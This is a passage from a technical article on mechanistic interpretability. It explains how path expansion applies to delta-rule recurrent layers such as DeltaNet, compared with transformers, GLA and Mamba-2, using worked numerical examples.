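# Path Expansion in Delta-Rule Recurrences with Non-Diagonal, Input-Dependent Transitions

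## Path expansion and delta-rule layers

Path expansion helps explain what a neural network computes by rewriting its output as a sum. Each term corresponds to one route from an input to the output, so an analyst can examine the routes separately. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, and its standard exposition covers transformers, the architecture behind most large language models.

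Delta-rule layers are an alternative to the attention layers of a transformer. A model with such layers reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a fixed-size matrix, its memory or state, from each token to the next. At each token, the layer multiplies the old memory by a transition matrix and then adds something new. In many recurrent layers the transition is a diagonal decay, which rescales each dimension of the memory without mixing them, so the paths are easy to list. The transition of a delta-rule layer mixes dimensions and differs from token to token, and the result depends on the order of the tokens. We can still expand such a layer into a sum over paths, but the sum looks quite different from a transformer's.

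### Transformers as sums of paths

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out path expansion for small attention-only transformers. They left out biases and layer normalization to simplify the algebra. In these models, an embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector. Each layer reads the vectors at all positions and adds its result to them, and the running sum at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

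An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its output to the stream independently of the others. If x_i is the stream at position i, the output of one head at position t is

Σ_i P_{t,i} W_OV x_i

where P_{t,i} is the weight that position t gives to position i, and W_OV is the product of the head's value and output matrices. Two separable pieces are at work here. The QK circuit (for query and key) produces the weights: the head takes the dot product of a query vector from position t with a key vector from each position up to t, and a softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The OV circuit (for output and value) determines what content the head moves from a position once it attends there.

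Elhage and colleagues found effects of this division of labour in trained one-layer models. A head that attends to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", not on the word in between.

The softmax is the only nonlinear step left in this stripped-down model, and it sits entirely inside P. So one can run the model once, record every attention pattern, and run it again with the recorded patterns in place of fresh ones. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. Write F_1, F_2, F_3 for the frozen heads of the first layer and G_1, G_2, G_3 for those of the second. A two-layer model with three heads per layer is then the product

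W_U (I + G_1 + G_2 + G_3)(I + F_1 + F_2 + F_3) W_E

in which each I stands for the part of the stream that bypasses a layer. Multiplying out the brackets gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. One is the direct path W_U W_E, which involves no other position and can only capture which token tends to follow which. Six terms pass through a single head. The remaining nine pass through a head in each layer, such as G_2 F_1, and Elhage and colleagues call these virtual attention heads, since each has an attention pattern of its own (the product of the two patterns) and an OV matrix of its own. Two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. With H heads per layer the count is (1 + H)², so twelve heads per layer already give 169 terms.

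A list of 16 or 169 terms is short, but the terms are large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full table for one head's OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues measured which terms matter without computing each one. They ran their two-layer model with frozen attention patterns and every head's output set to zero, which leaves only the direct path, and saved what each head would have produced. They then ran it again with the saved outputs in place of the zeros, which adds paths through one head. Each repetition adds paths through one more head, and the drop in loss from the previous run is the contribution of paths of that length. In their model, the virtual heads contributed little.

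However, freezing the attention patterns leaves out how they were computed. In a two-layer model, the first layer can alter the second layer's queries and keys. Induction heads, the best-known mechanism in these models, depend on this. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. It can do so because a first-layer head has already moved information about each token one position forward, into the next token's key. In the sum of paths, the induction head appears as an ordinary single-head term with a useful pattern, and the sum does not show where the pattern came from. Elhage and colleagues recover this information with a second path expansion, of the attention scores before the softmax.

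### Linear attention and interference

A transformer has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens, because the softmax compares each new query with every one of them. Without the softmax this is no longer necessary. The output at position t becomes a plain weighted sum, and one can regroup it:

o_t = Σ_{i≤t} v_i (k_iᵀ q_t) = (Σ_{i≤t} v_i k_iᵀ) q_t = S_t q_t

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value vectors, and S_t is a matrix with one row per value entry and one column per key entry. In linear attention, each token adds one outer product to this matrix, S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, without changing its size. As Irie and Gershman (2025) point out in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, the equivalence implies that without the softmax, a store of keys and values that grows without limit can do no more than a matrix of fixed size.

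This is the easiest case for path expansion. Each earlier token i has exactly one path within the layer to the output at position t. The path's weight is k_iᵀ q_t, which does not depend on the tokens between positions i and t.

It works less well as a memory. All keys have unit length from here on. Querying the memory with a stored key k_j returns v_j plus every other value multiplied by the overlap of its key with k_j. For example, the keys k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6. If their values are v_1 = 10 and v_2 = 5, a query with k_1 returns 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 13 instead of 10, and a query with k_2 returns 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11 instead of 5.

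Orthogonal keys would avoid this interference, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) concluded that a linear transformer may exceed its capacity once the sequence is longer than d, and that an additive memory has no good way to replace what it already holds. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Attention Architectures*, also treat interference as the main weakness that later designs try to fix.

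### The delta update

Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive write with an error-correcting one, which they took from a learning rule that Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. Before the layer writes anything, it reads out what the memory currently returns for the new key, S_{t−1}k_t. It then writes only a correction, proportional to the difference between the new value and this old reading:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ

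The layer computes the write strength β_t from the current token, so β_t can differ at every step. The resulting layer is called DeltaNet.

The same formula falls out of gradient descent. Measure how badly the memory recalls the new pair by the loss

L_t(S) = ½ ‖S k_t − v_t‖²

The gradient of this loss with respect to S is (S k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ, and one step against the gradient from S_{t−1}, with step size β_t, gives exactly the delta update. A DeltaNet layer therefore takes one gradient step per token, with its memory S as the parameters. Linear attention also takes gradient steps, but on the loss −v_tᵀ S k_t. The gradient of that loss is −v_t k_tᵀ, which doesn't depend on S, so the update is the same size whether the memory already returns the correct value or is far off. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang et al., 2024) offers this as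 an intuitive reason why linear transformers are worse than DeltaNet at retrieving information from their context.

In the numerical example, let both write strengths be 1. After the first token, the memory is the row (10, 0). The layer reads 6 from it with k_2, but the target is 5, so it writes a correction of −1 along k_2, which leaves the row (9.4, −0.8). A query with k_2 then returns exactly 5, and a query with k_1 returns 9.4, which is off by 0.6, compared with 3 for linear attention. With these numbers, the delta rule interferes much less than linear attention, but storing the newest pair exactly still makes the older one less accurate.

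Path expansion needs the update in another form. Collecting the terms that contain the old memory gives

S_t = S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

so each step consists of a transition, A_t = I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ, and a write, β_t v_t k_tᵀ. The value appears only in the write. The key appears in both.

Schlag and colleagues trained DeltaNet one token at a time, which is slow on modern hardware. Yang and colleagues found a way to process chunks of a sequence in parallel and trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. It did better at language modelling than Mamba and GLA, two recurrent designs with diagonal decays. Current open models use gated descendants of DeltaNet, which add learned forgetting, and usually combine them with some form of attention. Du (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, describes a 48-billion-parameter model with a layer called Kimi Delta Attention. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next,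 an August 2026 preview of the Qwen4 architecture, uses Gated DeltaNet, according to an introduction on the Korean forum PyTorchKR (2026). Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) also lists Gated DeltaNet for Olmicro, a family of small open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

### What one transition does

The matrix I − βkkᵀ is a generalized Householder matrix. It multiplies the part of a vector along k by 1 − β and leaves the part orthogonal to k unchanged. Each row of the memory is a vector in key space, so the transition acts on every row this way. Content stored under keys orthogonal to k_t is unchanged, while content stored under k_t shrinks, vanishes or changes sign, depending on β.

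| β | Factor along k | Matrix for k = (0.6, 0.8), row by row | Recall error at k after the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | unchanged |
| 1 | 0 | (0.64, −0.48), (−0.48, 0.36) | zero |
| 2 | −1 | (0.28, −0.96), (−0.96, −0.28) | same size, opposite sign |

At β = 0 the token does not change the memory. At β = 1 the transition is a projection that erases the memory's content along k. The write puts the new value there, and no later step can recover the old content from the memory. At β = 2 the transition is a reflection, the classical Householder matrix. Applying this matrix a second time undoes the first, as *Geometric and Dynamic Scaling in Deep Transformers* (2026) notes, so the transition loses no information.

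The last column of the table follows from the gradient reading. One update multiplies the recall error by 1 − β, so when β = 2 the error changes sign but stays the same size. This reflection is useless for storing a value, and the layers of Schlag et al. and Yang et al. never produce it because they pass β through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Reflections are useful for state tracking, which means keeping the current condition of a system up to date through a series of changes.

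The off-diagonal entries in the table make these transitions "non-diagonal". *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) writes out the reflection for a key in the plane at angle θ/2 to the first axis, and its off-diagonal entries are −sin θ. They are zero only when the key lies along a coordinate axis. A change of coordinates can remove them for a single token, since every matrix of this form is diagonal in a basis that includes its own key. But the next token has a different key and needs a different basis. A single basis works for all tokens only if any two of their keys are either parallel or orthogonal, and then there is no partial overlap between keys to cause trouble.

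### Linear given the keys

Freezing attention patterns has a close counterpart in DeltaNet. We run a layer once, record its keys, queries and write strengths, and hold these fixed in a second run. If the memory starts empty, the outputs are a linear function of the values. In the example, doubling both values, to 20 and 10, doubles the reading at k_1 from 9.4 to 18.8.

Changing a key has a different effect from changing a value. Moving the second key from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), with everything else fixed, lowers the reading at k_1 from 9.4 to 7.6. This is partly because the weight on the first token's value drops from 0.64 to 0.36, although neither that token's key nor the query has changed. In linear attention that weight would be 1 in both cases. In a delta-rule layer, changing a key changes a transition, which acts on everything the memory already holds. In a real model the keys, values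 and write strengths all come from the same token vectors, so an edit to the text generally changes all of them together. The layer is linear in the values only when the keys and write strengths are held fixed.

With the keys frozen, the example is small enough to expand completely. For a query q and write strengths of 1, the output is

v_1 (k_1ᵀq) − v_1 (k_1ᵀk_2)(k_2ᵀq) + v_2 (k_2ᵀq)

and for q = k_1 this comes to 10 − 3.6 + 3 = 9.4. Linear attention has the first and the last of these terms. The middle one exists because of the transition. It carries the first value by a hop from k_1 to k_2, with the key overlap 0.6 as its weight, and from there to the query, with another factor of 0.6, and the minus sign marks it as an erasure. In a transformer with frozen patterns, content can stop at an intermediate token only by passing through a second layer. Here it does so inside a single layer,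 and every further token between the source and the output adds another possible stop.

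## Gated linear attention and Mamba-2: one route per channel

With a diagonal decay, content cannot hop from one key to another on its way to the output. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, added such a decay to linear attention. Their layer, GLA, keeps the additive write but first multiplies the old memory by a diagonal matrix:

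S_t = S_{t−1} diag(a_t) + v_t k_tᵀ

The layer computes the vector a_t from token t, with one number between 0 and 1 for each key channel (column of the memory). A value near 1 keeps the column and a value near 0 clears it.

### Unrolling the recurrence

Starting from an empty memory and substituting each state into the next gives, after three tokens,

S_3 = v_1 k_1ᵀ diag(a_2) diag(a_3) + v_2 k_2ᵀ diag(a_3) + v_3 k_3ᵀ

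In general, the output at position t is the sum of the values v_i, each multiplied by the weight

w_{t,i} = Σ_c k_i[c] · (a_{i+1}[c] ⋯ a_t[c]) · q_t[c]

where c runs over the key channels. Each term of this sum is one path. The value enters channel c with strength k_i[c], shrinks at every later token, and leaves through q_t[c]. It cannot change channels on the way, so there are exactly d_k paths from token i to output t, whether two tokens lie between them or two thousand.

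In this example, the first key is k_1 = (0.6, 0.8), the query at the third token is q = (1, 0.5), and the decays are (0.5, 0.9) at the second token and (0.8, 0.5) at the third.

| Channel | Key entry | Product of decays | Query entry | Weight of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The first token's value therefore reaches the output with weight 0.42. Without the decays the weight would be 1.

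A more general framework explains why each channel has only one path. *Trading Complexity for Expressivity Through Structured Generalized Linear Token Mixing* (Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues, 2026) writes a layer's outputs as Y = (I − B)⁻¹AX, where A holds the direct influence of inputs on outputs and B holds the influence of earlier outputs on later ones. The inverse expands into I + B + B² + …, where Bⁿ sums over all chains of n steps. In a diagonal recurrence, each state depends only on the one before it, so B has nonzero entries only directly below its diagonal, and a single chain connects any two positions.

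If B is dense, many chains connect them, and this affects what the layer can do. On a synthetic multi-hop recall task, Fagnou and colleagues measured 99.8% accuracy for a dense recurrence, 39.2% for attention, and 27.2% for a diagonal state-space model. The time per token and the cache grow in proportion to sequence length for the first two, while the diagonal model's time per token stays constant.

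### When order matters

Diagonal matrices commute, so if the second and third tokens swap their decays, the products in the table and the weight of 0.42 stay the same.

The logarithms of the decays also add across tokens. In channel 1 the sum is −0.693 − 0.223 = −0.916, the logarithm of 0.4. We can therefore divide the forgetting among the tokens that caused it. The second token accounts for about three quarters of it in channel 1, and the third token for most of it in channel 2. We lose this property once the transitions mix channels.

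Implementations rely on it too. If b_t is the running product of all decays up to token t, the decay between tokens i and t is b_t / b_i. GLA is therefore equivalent to linear attention with keys k_i / b_i and queries q_t ⊙ b_t, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Over a long sequence, b_t becomes tiny and the rescaled keys become very large, so Yang and colleagues instead compute the decay between tokens by subtracting running sums of logarithms.

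Order still matters in one respect, because a decay affects only what is already in the memory. If the second token has the same key as the first, its write still comes after its own decay, so only the third token's decay shrinks it. Its weight is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.68. Swapping the second and third tokens' decays changes this weight to 0.66 but leaves the first token's at 0.42. A value's weight therefore depends on which decays came after its write, but not on their order.

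### Mamba-2: a mask on linear attention

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified the decay further. Each head of their Mamba-2 layer uses a single number a_t for all channels, so the transition is a_t I. The product of decays then moves outside the sum over channels:

w_{t,i} = (a_{i+1} ⋯ a_t)(k_iᵀ q_t)

The second factor is the weight from ordinary linear attention. The first factor gives the entries of a mask L, a triangular matrix of decay products. The full token weight matrix is L ∘ (QKᵀ), where Q and K hold the queries and keys as rows and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. If every a_t is 1, every nonzero entry of the mask is 1 and the result is linear attention. RetNet, an earlier design, uses one constant decay γ, so its mask entries are γ^{t−i} and depend only on distance. Mamba-2 computes its decays from the tokens, so one token can greatly reduce the weight of earlier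 tokens while the next barely changes it. For a sequence of T tokens, T − 1 numbers determine the whole mask.

With scalar decays of 0.5 and 0.8, the weight in the example falls from 1 to 0.4, and channel 1's share of it stays at 60%. In the GLA version, its share drops from 60% to 57% because the channels decay at different rates. A Mamba-2 head scales all of an old key's features equally, so it cannot reduce one and keep another.

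Dao and Gu accepted this restriction for speed. It lets the layer use the matrix-multiplication units of modern chips, and their algorithm runs 2 to 8 times as fast as the optimized scan in the original Mamba. The restriction probably reduces quality somewhat. In a small ablation with 340-million-parameter models, Yang and colleagues found that scalar decays computed from the input worked much better than RetNet's constant ones, but separate decays per channel worked better still.

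### Scalar weights and structured dynamics

The original Mamba has the least restricted decay of the three, because every memory entry has its own. The entries still don't mix, so the path count per value channel is unchanged. However, each value channel has its own decays and therefore its own token weight matrix, whereas all value channels in a GLA or Mamba-2 head share one.

*How Many Heads Make an SSM?* (Ghodsi, 2025) describes this difference for a broad class of layers in which input x_i contributes W_{t,i} x_i to output t, where W_{t,i} is a matrix that may depend on the whole sequence. In a factorized model, W_{t,i} is a scalar weight times a value matrix V shared by all pairs of positions. With structured dynamics, W_{t,i} comes from a product of state transitions, and different pairs can have matrices that are not multiples of each other.

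Ghodsi proves that the gap exists using a two-dimensional system that rotates its state by 90 degrees at every step. Given the input (1, 0) followed by zeros, the system's first two outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A single factorized head can only produce two multiples of the same vector Vx_1, so its summed squared error is at least 1. More heads close the gap. For a linear system with fixed transitions, if the matrices for different time lags span k dimensions, k heads are necessary and, with suitable positional features, sufficient. Ghodsi also trained models with one to nine heads to imitate systems with k = 2, 4 and 8, and the error dropped sharply as the number of heads approached k.

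Whether GLA counts as factorized depends on the definition. Ghodsi first defines the scalar weight as a function of the two tokens at either end, which would exclude GLA because its weights also depend on the tokens in between. The theorem about the gap allows the scalar to depend on the whole input, and by that standard a GLA or Mamba-2 head is factorized. The original Mamba is not, because its W_{t,i} has a different weight for each channel. A DeltaNet head is also factorized, because its transitions act on the key side of the memory, not the values, but its scalar arises differently from GLA's.

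### Token weights in trained models

In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) extracted these token weight matrices from trained Mamba models and used them in place of a transformer's attention patterns. Each channel has its own matrix, and the smallest Vision Mamba, an image model whose tokens are patches of a picture, has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has 3 heads. They therefore averaged the matrices over channels, then combined the layers with methods that others had developed for transformers.

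They tested the resulting heatmaps on ImageNet photographs. In one test they blacked out pixels in order of supposed relevance and measured the classifier's accuracy. In another they compared the heatmaps with the true outlines of the objects. The raw Mamba weights located objects better than raw transformer attention, with 67.6% of pixels correct against 59.7%. With a more elaborate attribution method that also uses gradients, the transformer did better.

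These matrices cover only the recurrence, and a Mamba block contains more than that. A short convolution first blends each token with its recent neighbours, an activation function called SiLU follows, and an output gate rescales the result. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, folded all of these into one matrix per channel:

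H = (gate) · (recurrence) · (activation) · (convolution)

The convolution is already linear. The gate multiplies each position by a number, so it becomes a diagonal matrix once its values are frozen. SiLU(z) equals z times sigmoid(z), so freezing the sigmoid factor makes the activation a diagonal matrix too. For Mamba-2 they added another diagonal matrix for the normalization, and they derived similar products for RWKV and Griffin, two other recurrent designs.

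| Attribution heatmaps | Accuracy, most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | Accuracy, least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Pixels correct against object outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Mamba, recurrence only (Ali and colleagues) | 16.6% | 39.6% | 74.7% |
| Vision Mamba, whole block (Wolf and colleagues) | 11.4% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Vision transformer | 15.4% | 48.1% | 79.3% |

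Comparing the first two rows is more informative because both describe the same kind of model. A difference between Mamba and the transformer may partly reflect how blacked-out patches affect each model, as Ali and colleagues suspected. Most of the improvement comes from the convolution and the gate. Without the convolution, the share of correct pixels falls from 79.6% to 70.0%, and without the gate it falls to 75.1%. Dropping the SiLU factor lowers it by only 0.3 points.

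The gains on text were smaller. The whole-block matrices improved the scores of Mamba language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on a question-answering dataset, by about 2% in a test that adds the most relevant words first and by at least 10% in one that removes the least relevant words first. Wolf and colleagues report results for RWKV on film reviews that are comparable to Mamba's.

In the later paper *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) address a problem with separating the contributions of individual tokens. The convolution blends several tokens before SiLU is applied, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Their method applies SiLU to each token's part separately, which introduces some error. They trained small Mamba-2 models to copy a string of 50 tokens, a task where the correct pattern of weights is known, and scored how well each method recovered it. LaTIM scored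 0.98 (where 1 is perfect), and the matrices of Ali and colleagues scored 0.79. On the original Mamba, the scores were closer, at 0.88 and 0.84. They did not compare LaTIM with the whole-block matrices, which freeze the sigmoid instead. Freezing it makes the split between tokens exact for the given input, apart from bias terms, but ignores each token's effect on the sigmoid.

Pitorro and Treviso also eliminated the decomposition error in a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters by deleting the SiLU activation after the convolution and continuing training. With SiLU, the error had risen from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third. Translation quality barely changed (83.3 against 83.4 on the COMET scale). This result covers only one model and one task, but it suggests that the activation may not be useful enough to justify how much harder it makes the analysis.

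Researchers have kept using these tools, mainly on image-style models. *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) presents an interactive viewer for attention patterns, and *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) applies hidden attention to a model that scores how proteins fit together. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (October 2026) still described hidden attention and LaTIM as ways to explain Vision Mamba, and listed SiLU, the selective recurrence and the output gate as sources of difficulty.

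### What stays frozen

All of these matrices are computed with the decays held fixed, but the decays are nonlinear functions of the input. GLA passes a linear function of the token through a sigmoid and takes the 16th root, which pushes the result towards 1 and slows forgetting. Mamba and Mamba-2 use an exponential of a softplus, a smooth function that is always positive. Suppose an edit to the second token in the example lowers its first decay from 0.5 to 0.25. The first token's weight falls from 0.42 to 0.30, although its key, its value and the query are unchanged. This drop can be traced to the second token using the logarithms, but explaining why its decay became stronger requires a separate analysis of the layers that feed into the decay.

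GLA normalizes each head's output before the output gate. The normalization factor depends on all the paths together, so their contributions add up to the layer's output only if we also freeze that factor. For example, doubling every value in the sequence doubles every path's contribution before normalization but leaves the normalized output essentially unchanged.

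## DeltaNet: ordered products and a growing number of paths

In GLA and Mamba-2, the tokens between a write and an output change the value's weight by multiplying it, channel by channel, by numbers. In DeltaNet they multiply by matrices. Starting from an empty memory and substituting each state into the next gives

o_t = Σ_{i≤t} β_i v_i (k_iᵀ A_{i+1} A_{i+2} ⋯ A_t q_t)

where A_j = I − β_j k_j k_jᵀ, and the term for i = t contains no transitions. The bracket is a single number, so each value still reaches the output with one scalar weight. In their DeltaNet paper, Yang and colleagues wrote these weights as an "attention" matrix and suggested that it could be useful for interpreting recurrent networks. (Their formula for an entry leaves out β_i, which is needed to reproduce the layer's output.)

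### One path for each subset of later tokens

Each transition is a difference of two terms, I and β_j k_j k_jᵀ, so every later token doubles the number of terms when we multiply out the product. Taking I means that the path skips token j. Taking −β_j k_j k_jᵀ means that the path stops there: it picks up the overlap with k_j, a factor of β_j and a minus sign, and continues from k_j. For the first of three tokens, with β_1 = 1, the result is

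k_1ᵀA_2A_3q = k_1ᵀq − β_2(k_1ᵀk_2)(k_2ᵀq) − β_3(k_1ᵀk_3)(k_3ᵀq) + β_2β_3(k_1ᵀk_2)(k_2ᵀk_3)(k_3ᵀq)

In general, a path from token i that stops at tokens j_1 < j_2 < … < j_m has the weight

(−1)^m β_i β_{j_1} ⋯ β_{j_m} (k_iᵀk_{j_1})(k_{j_1}ᵀk_{j_2}) ⋯ (k_{j_m}ᵀq_t)

Such a path makes m hops, all forward in time, so the set of tokens it stops at determines the whole path. If all the overlaps are positive, paths with an even number of hops add to the value's weight and paths with an odd number reduce it. Each negative overlap along a path flips the sign of that path's contribution.

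Token i is followed by t − i tokens, so it has 2^(t−i) paths to the output. Adding these up over all source tokens gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(t−1) = 2^t − 1. For a sequence of 20 tokens, a single head in a single layer already has more than a million paths. The two-layer transformer with twelve heads per layer had 169 terms for a text of any length, although each of those terms covers all pairs of positions.

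The blog post *DeltaNet Explained (Part II)*, which accompanies the DeltaNet paper, describes the same growth in a different context, computing the layer with a parallel scan. The scan multiplies neighbouring transitions in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. If every product is kept as an explicit sum, each round squares the number of terms, so the post concludes that one might as well store the products as dense matrices. It gives the number of terms after L tokens as L^(log c), where c is the number per transition, but squaring at each of the log L rounds gives c^L, which here is 2^L.

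### Counting by tokens or by coordinates

The previous section counted paths by key channel. We can do this for DeltaNet too. A path then enters the memory in one channel, and at each later token it can move to any other channel, because A_j generally has no zero entries. With ten later tokens, the path passes through eleven channels in turn. In the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5, a family of open language models, each key has 128 entries, according to *ArchSpace* (2026). With keys of this size the counts are:

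| Layer | How we expand it | Paths from one token across ten later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal decay | By channel | 128 |
| DeltaNet | By subset of later tokens | 2^10 = 1,024 |
| DeltaNet | By channel | 128^11, about 1.5 × 10^23 |

Both DeltaNet rows add up to exactly the same weight. The channel expansion is the fair one for comparing the two kinds of layer, since a diagonal decay sets all but 128 of the 1.5 × 10^23 products to zero. The subset expansion is far better for interpreting a DeltaNet layer. It is shorter, and its terms are indexed by tokens, so we can say that a particular later token erased part of an earlier value. The terms of the channel expansion are indexed by coordinates, which have no special role in the DeltaNet recurrence.

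For example, suppose the key is (1, 0), the query is (0.8, 0.6), and there are no later tokens. The first channel contributes 0.8 and the second contributes 0. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, the channels contribute about 0.1 and 0.7 instead. The output and every path in the subset expansion stay the same, because the paths consist only of dot products and write strengths. In GLA, we could not rotate the keys and queries this freely, because each decay applies to a particular channel.

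The number of paths therefore depends partly on how we write the product. Even Mamba-2's decays of 0.5 and 0.8 expand into four terms if we write them as (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1. This expansion is unnecessary, because the product is 0.4 and each token has its own factor in it. DeltaNet has no such factor for each token, because how much a token changes an earlier value's weight depends on which other tokens come before and after it.

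### When two transitions commute

To see where order comes in, multiply two transitions:

A_1A_2 = I − β_1k_1k_1ᵀ − β_2k_2k_2ᵀ + β_1β_2(k_1ᵀk_2) k_1k_2ᵀ

Reversing the order changes only the last term, in which k_2k_1ᵀ replaces k_1k_2ᵀ. The difference, called the commutator, is

A_1A_2 − A_2A_1 = β_1β_2 (k_1ᵀk_2)(k_1k_2ᵀ − k_2k_1ᵀ)

The direct path and the one-hop paths are thus the same in either order. Order matters only for paths that stop at both tokens.

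If θ is the angle between the keys, then k_1ᵀk_2 = cos θ. The matrix k_1k_2ᵀ − k_2k_1ᵀ turns vectors in the plane of the two keys by 90 degrees, scales them by |sin θ|, and sends everything orthogonal to that plane to zero. The most that the commutator can stretch a vector is therefore

β_1β_2 |cos θ sin θ|

This is zero for orthogonal keys, because each token changes only a component that the other leaves alone. It is also zero for parallel keys, because both tokens rescale the same direction and the order of scalar multiplication doesn't matter. It peaks at 45 degrees, where it equals β_1β_2/2. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (Rochau, 2026) works out an example at this angle with both write strengths equal to ½. The nonzero entries of the commutator are 1/8 and −1/8, as the formula predicts.

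Rochau also proves that a set of transitions can all be diagonalized in one shared basis exactly when each is diagonalizable and every pair commutes. Partly overlapping keys rule out such a basis, so for almost any choice of weights, DeltaNet falls outside the class that contains GLA and Mamba-2. A head whose keys all lie along one line would be an exception.

One can still get rid of the matrices by changing the basis at every token. Let P_t be the running product A_1A_2⋯A_t. If no write strength equals 1, every transition has an inverse, and the weight of token i becomes

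β_i (k_iᵀP_i⁻¹)(P_t q_t)

This looks like linear attention, with one path per token. As Rochau points out, the same rewriting works for any layer with invertible transitions. But the new key depends on all tokens up to i and the new query on all tokens up to t, so the keys and queries still contain the paths. The inverse also multiplies the content along a key by 1/(1 − β), which is a factor of 100 when β = 0.99.

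Some designers want the order of transitions to matter, and *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) notes that a line of work uses these non-commuting transitions for state tracking. The layer in *Streaming Recurrent Memory* (Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood, 2026) has a matrix memory with diagonal decays for recall and a separate vector with generalized Householder transitions for tracking. Neither enters the other's update. The paths through the matrix memory remain easy to list, and only the vector depends on the order of the transitions.

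### Three tokens, path by path

In this example, all write strengths are 1, the keys are k_1 = (1, 0), k_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and k_3 = (0, 1), and the query after the third token is q = (0.8, 0.6). Two tokens follow the first, so the first value has four paths. The overlaps between keys are k_1ᵀk_2 = 0.6, k_1ᵀk_3 = 0 and k_2ᵀk_3 = 0.8, and the query's overlaps with the three keys are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.6.

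| Path of the first value | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| k_1 → q | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| k_1 → k_2 → q | −(0.6 × 0.96) | −0.576 |
| k_1 → k_3 → q | −(0 × 0.6) | 0 |
| k_1 → k_2 → k_3 → q | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.288 |
| Sum | | 0.512 |

Linear attention would return the direct path. The query is close to the first key, so it recovers 80% of the first value.

The second path is an erasure. The memory returns 0.6 v_1 for k_2, so the second token adds −0.6 v_1 under that key. The query overlaps strongly with k_2, so it retrieves most of this negative term.

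The third path is zero because k_3 is orthogonal to k_1, so the third token's key retrieves none of the first value's original content.

In the last path, the third token partly undoes the second token's erasure. The memory now holds the negative copy of v_1 under k_2 like any other content, and k_3 overlaps k_2 by 0.8. When the third token clears the k_3 direction, it therefore removes part of the negative copy, which raises the weight of v_1 again. The third token affects the first value, even though k_1 and k_3 are orthogonal, only because the second token came between them.

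We can check the sum by computing k_1ᵀA_2A_3, the direction in which the state stores v_1, one step at a time. We start with k_1ᵀ = (1, 0). Multiplying by A_2 gives (0.64, −0.48), and multiplying by A_3 sets the second coordinate to zero, leaving (0.64, 0). The dot product with q is 0.512, as before. The complete output has seven paths, four for v_1, two for v_2 and one for v_3, and equals 0.512 v_1 + 0.48 v_2 + 0.6 v_3.

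If we swap the second and third tokens but keep the query, the token with key (0, 1) comes first and removes nothing of v_1. The token with key (0.6, 0.8) then leaves (0.64, −0.48), and no later token removes the −0.48. The weight of v_1 falls to 0.8 − 0.576 = 0.224. The direct path and the erasure are unchanged, and the drop of 0.288 is exactly the weight of the two-hop path that the swap eliminated. The new two-hop path, through (0, 1) and then (0.6, 0.8), has zero weight because its first overlap is zero.

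In the GLA example, the same kind of swap left the first token's weight at 0.42. Rochau turns this difference into a test. Suppose a linear attention layer has a finite number of channels, each of which computes its decay from one token at a time by the same rule at every position. Then swapping two tokens strictly between the source and the token that reads the memory cannot change the source's weight, even if the decays are complex numbers that rotate the state, as in Mamba-3. If a swap does change the weight, no layer of this kind can reproduce that change or approximate it arbitrarily well. To apply the test to the DeltaNet example, we can add a fourth token with write strength 0 that reads the memory. The weights are again 0.512 and 0.224, so DeltaNet falls outside this class.

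In a real model, one has to swap the keys and write strengths that enter the recurrence, rather than words in the text. Many of these models first apply a short convolution, so swapping two words changes several keys and can change the weight even in a layer with diagonal decays.

### When a few paths are enough

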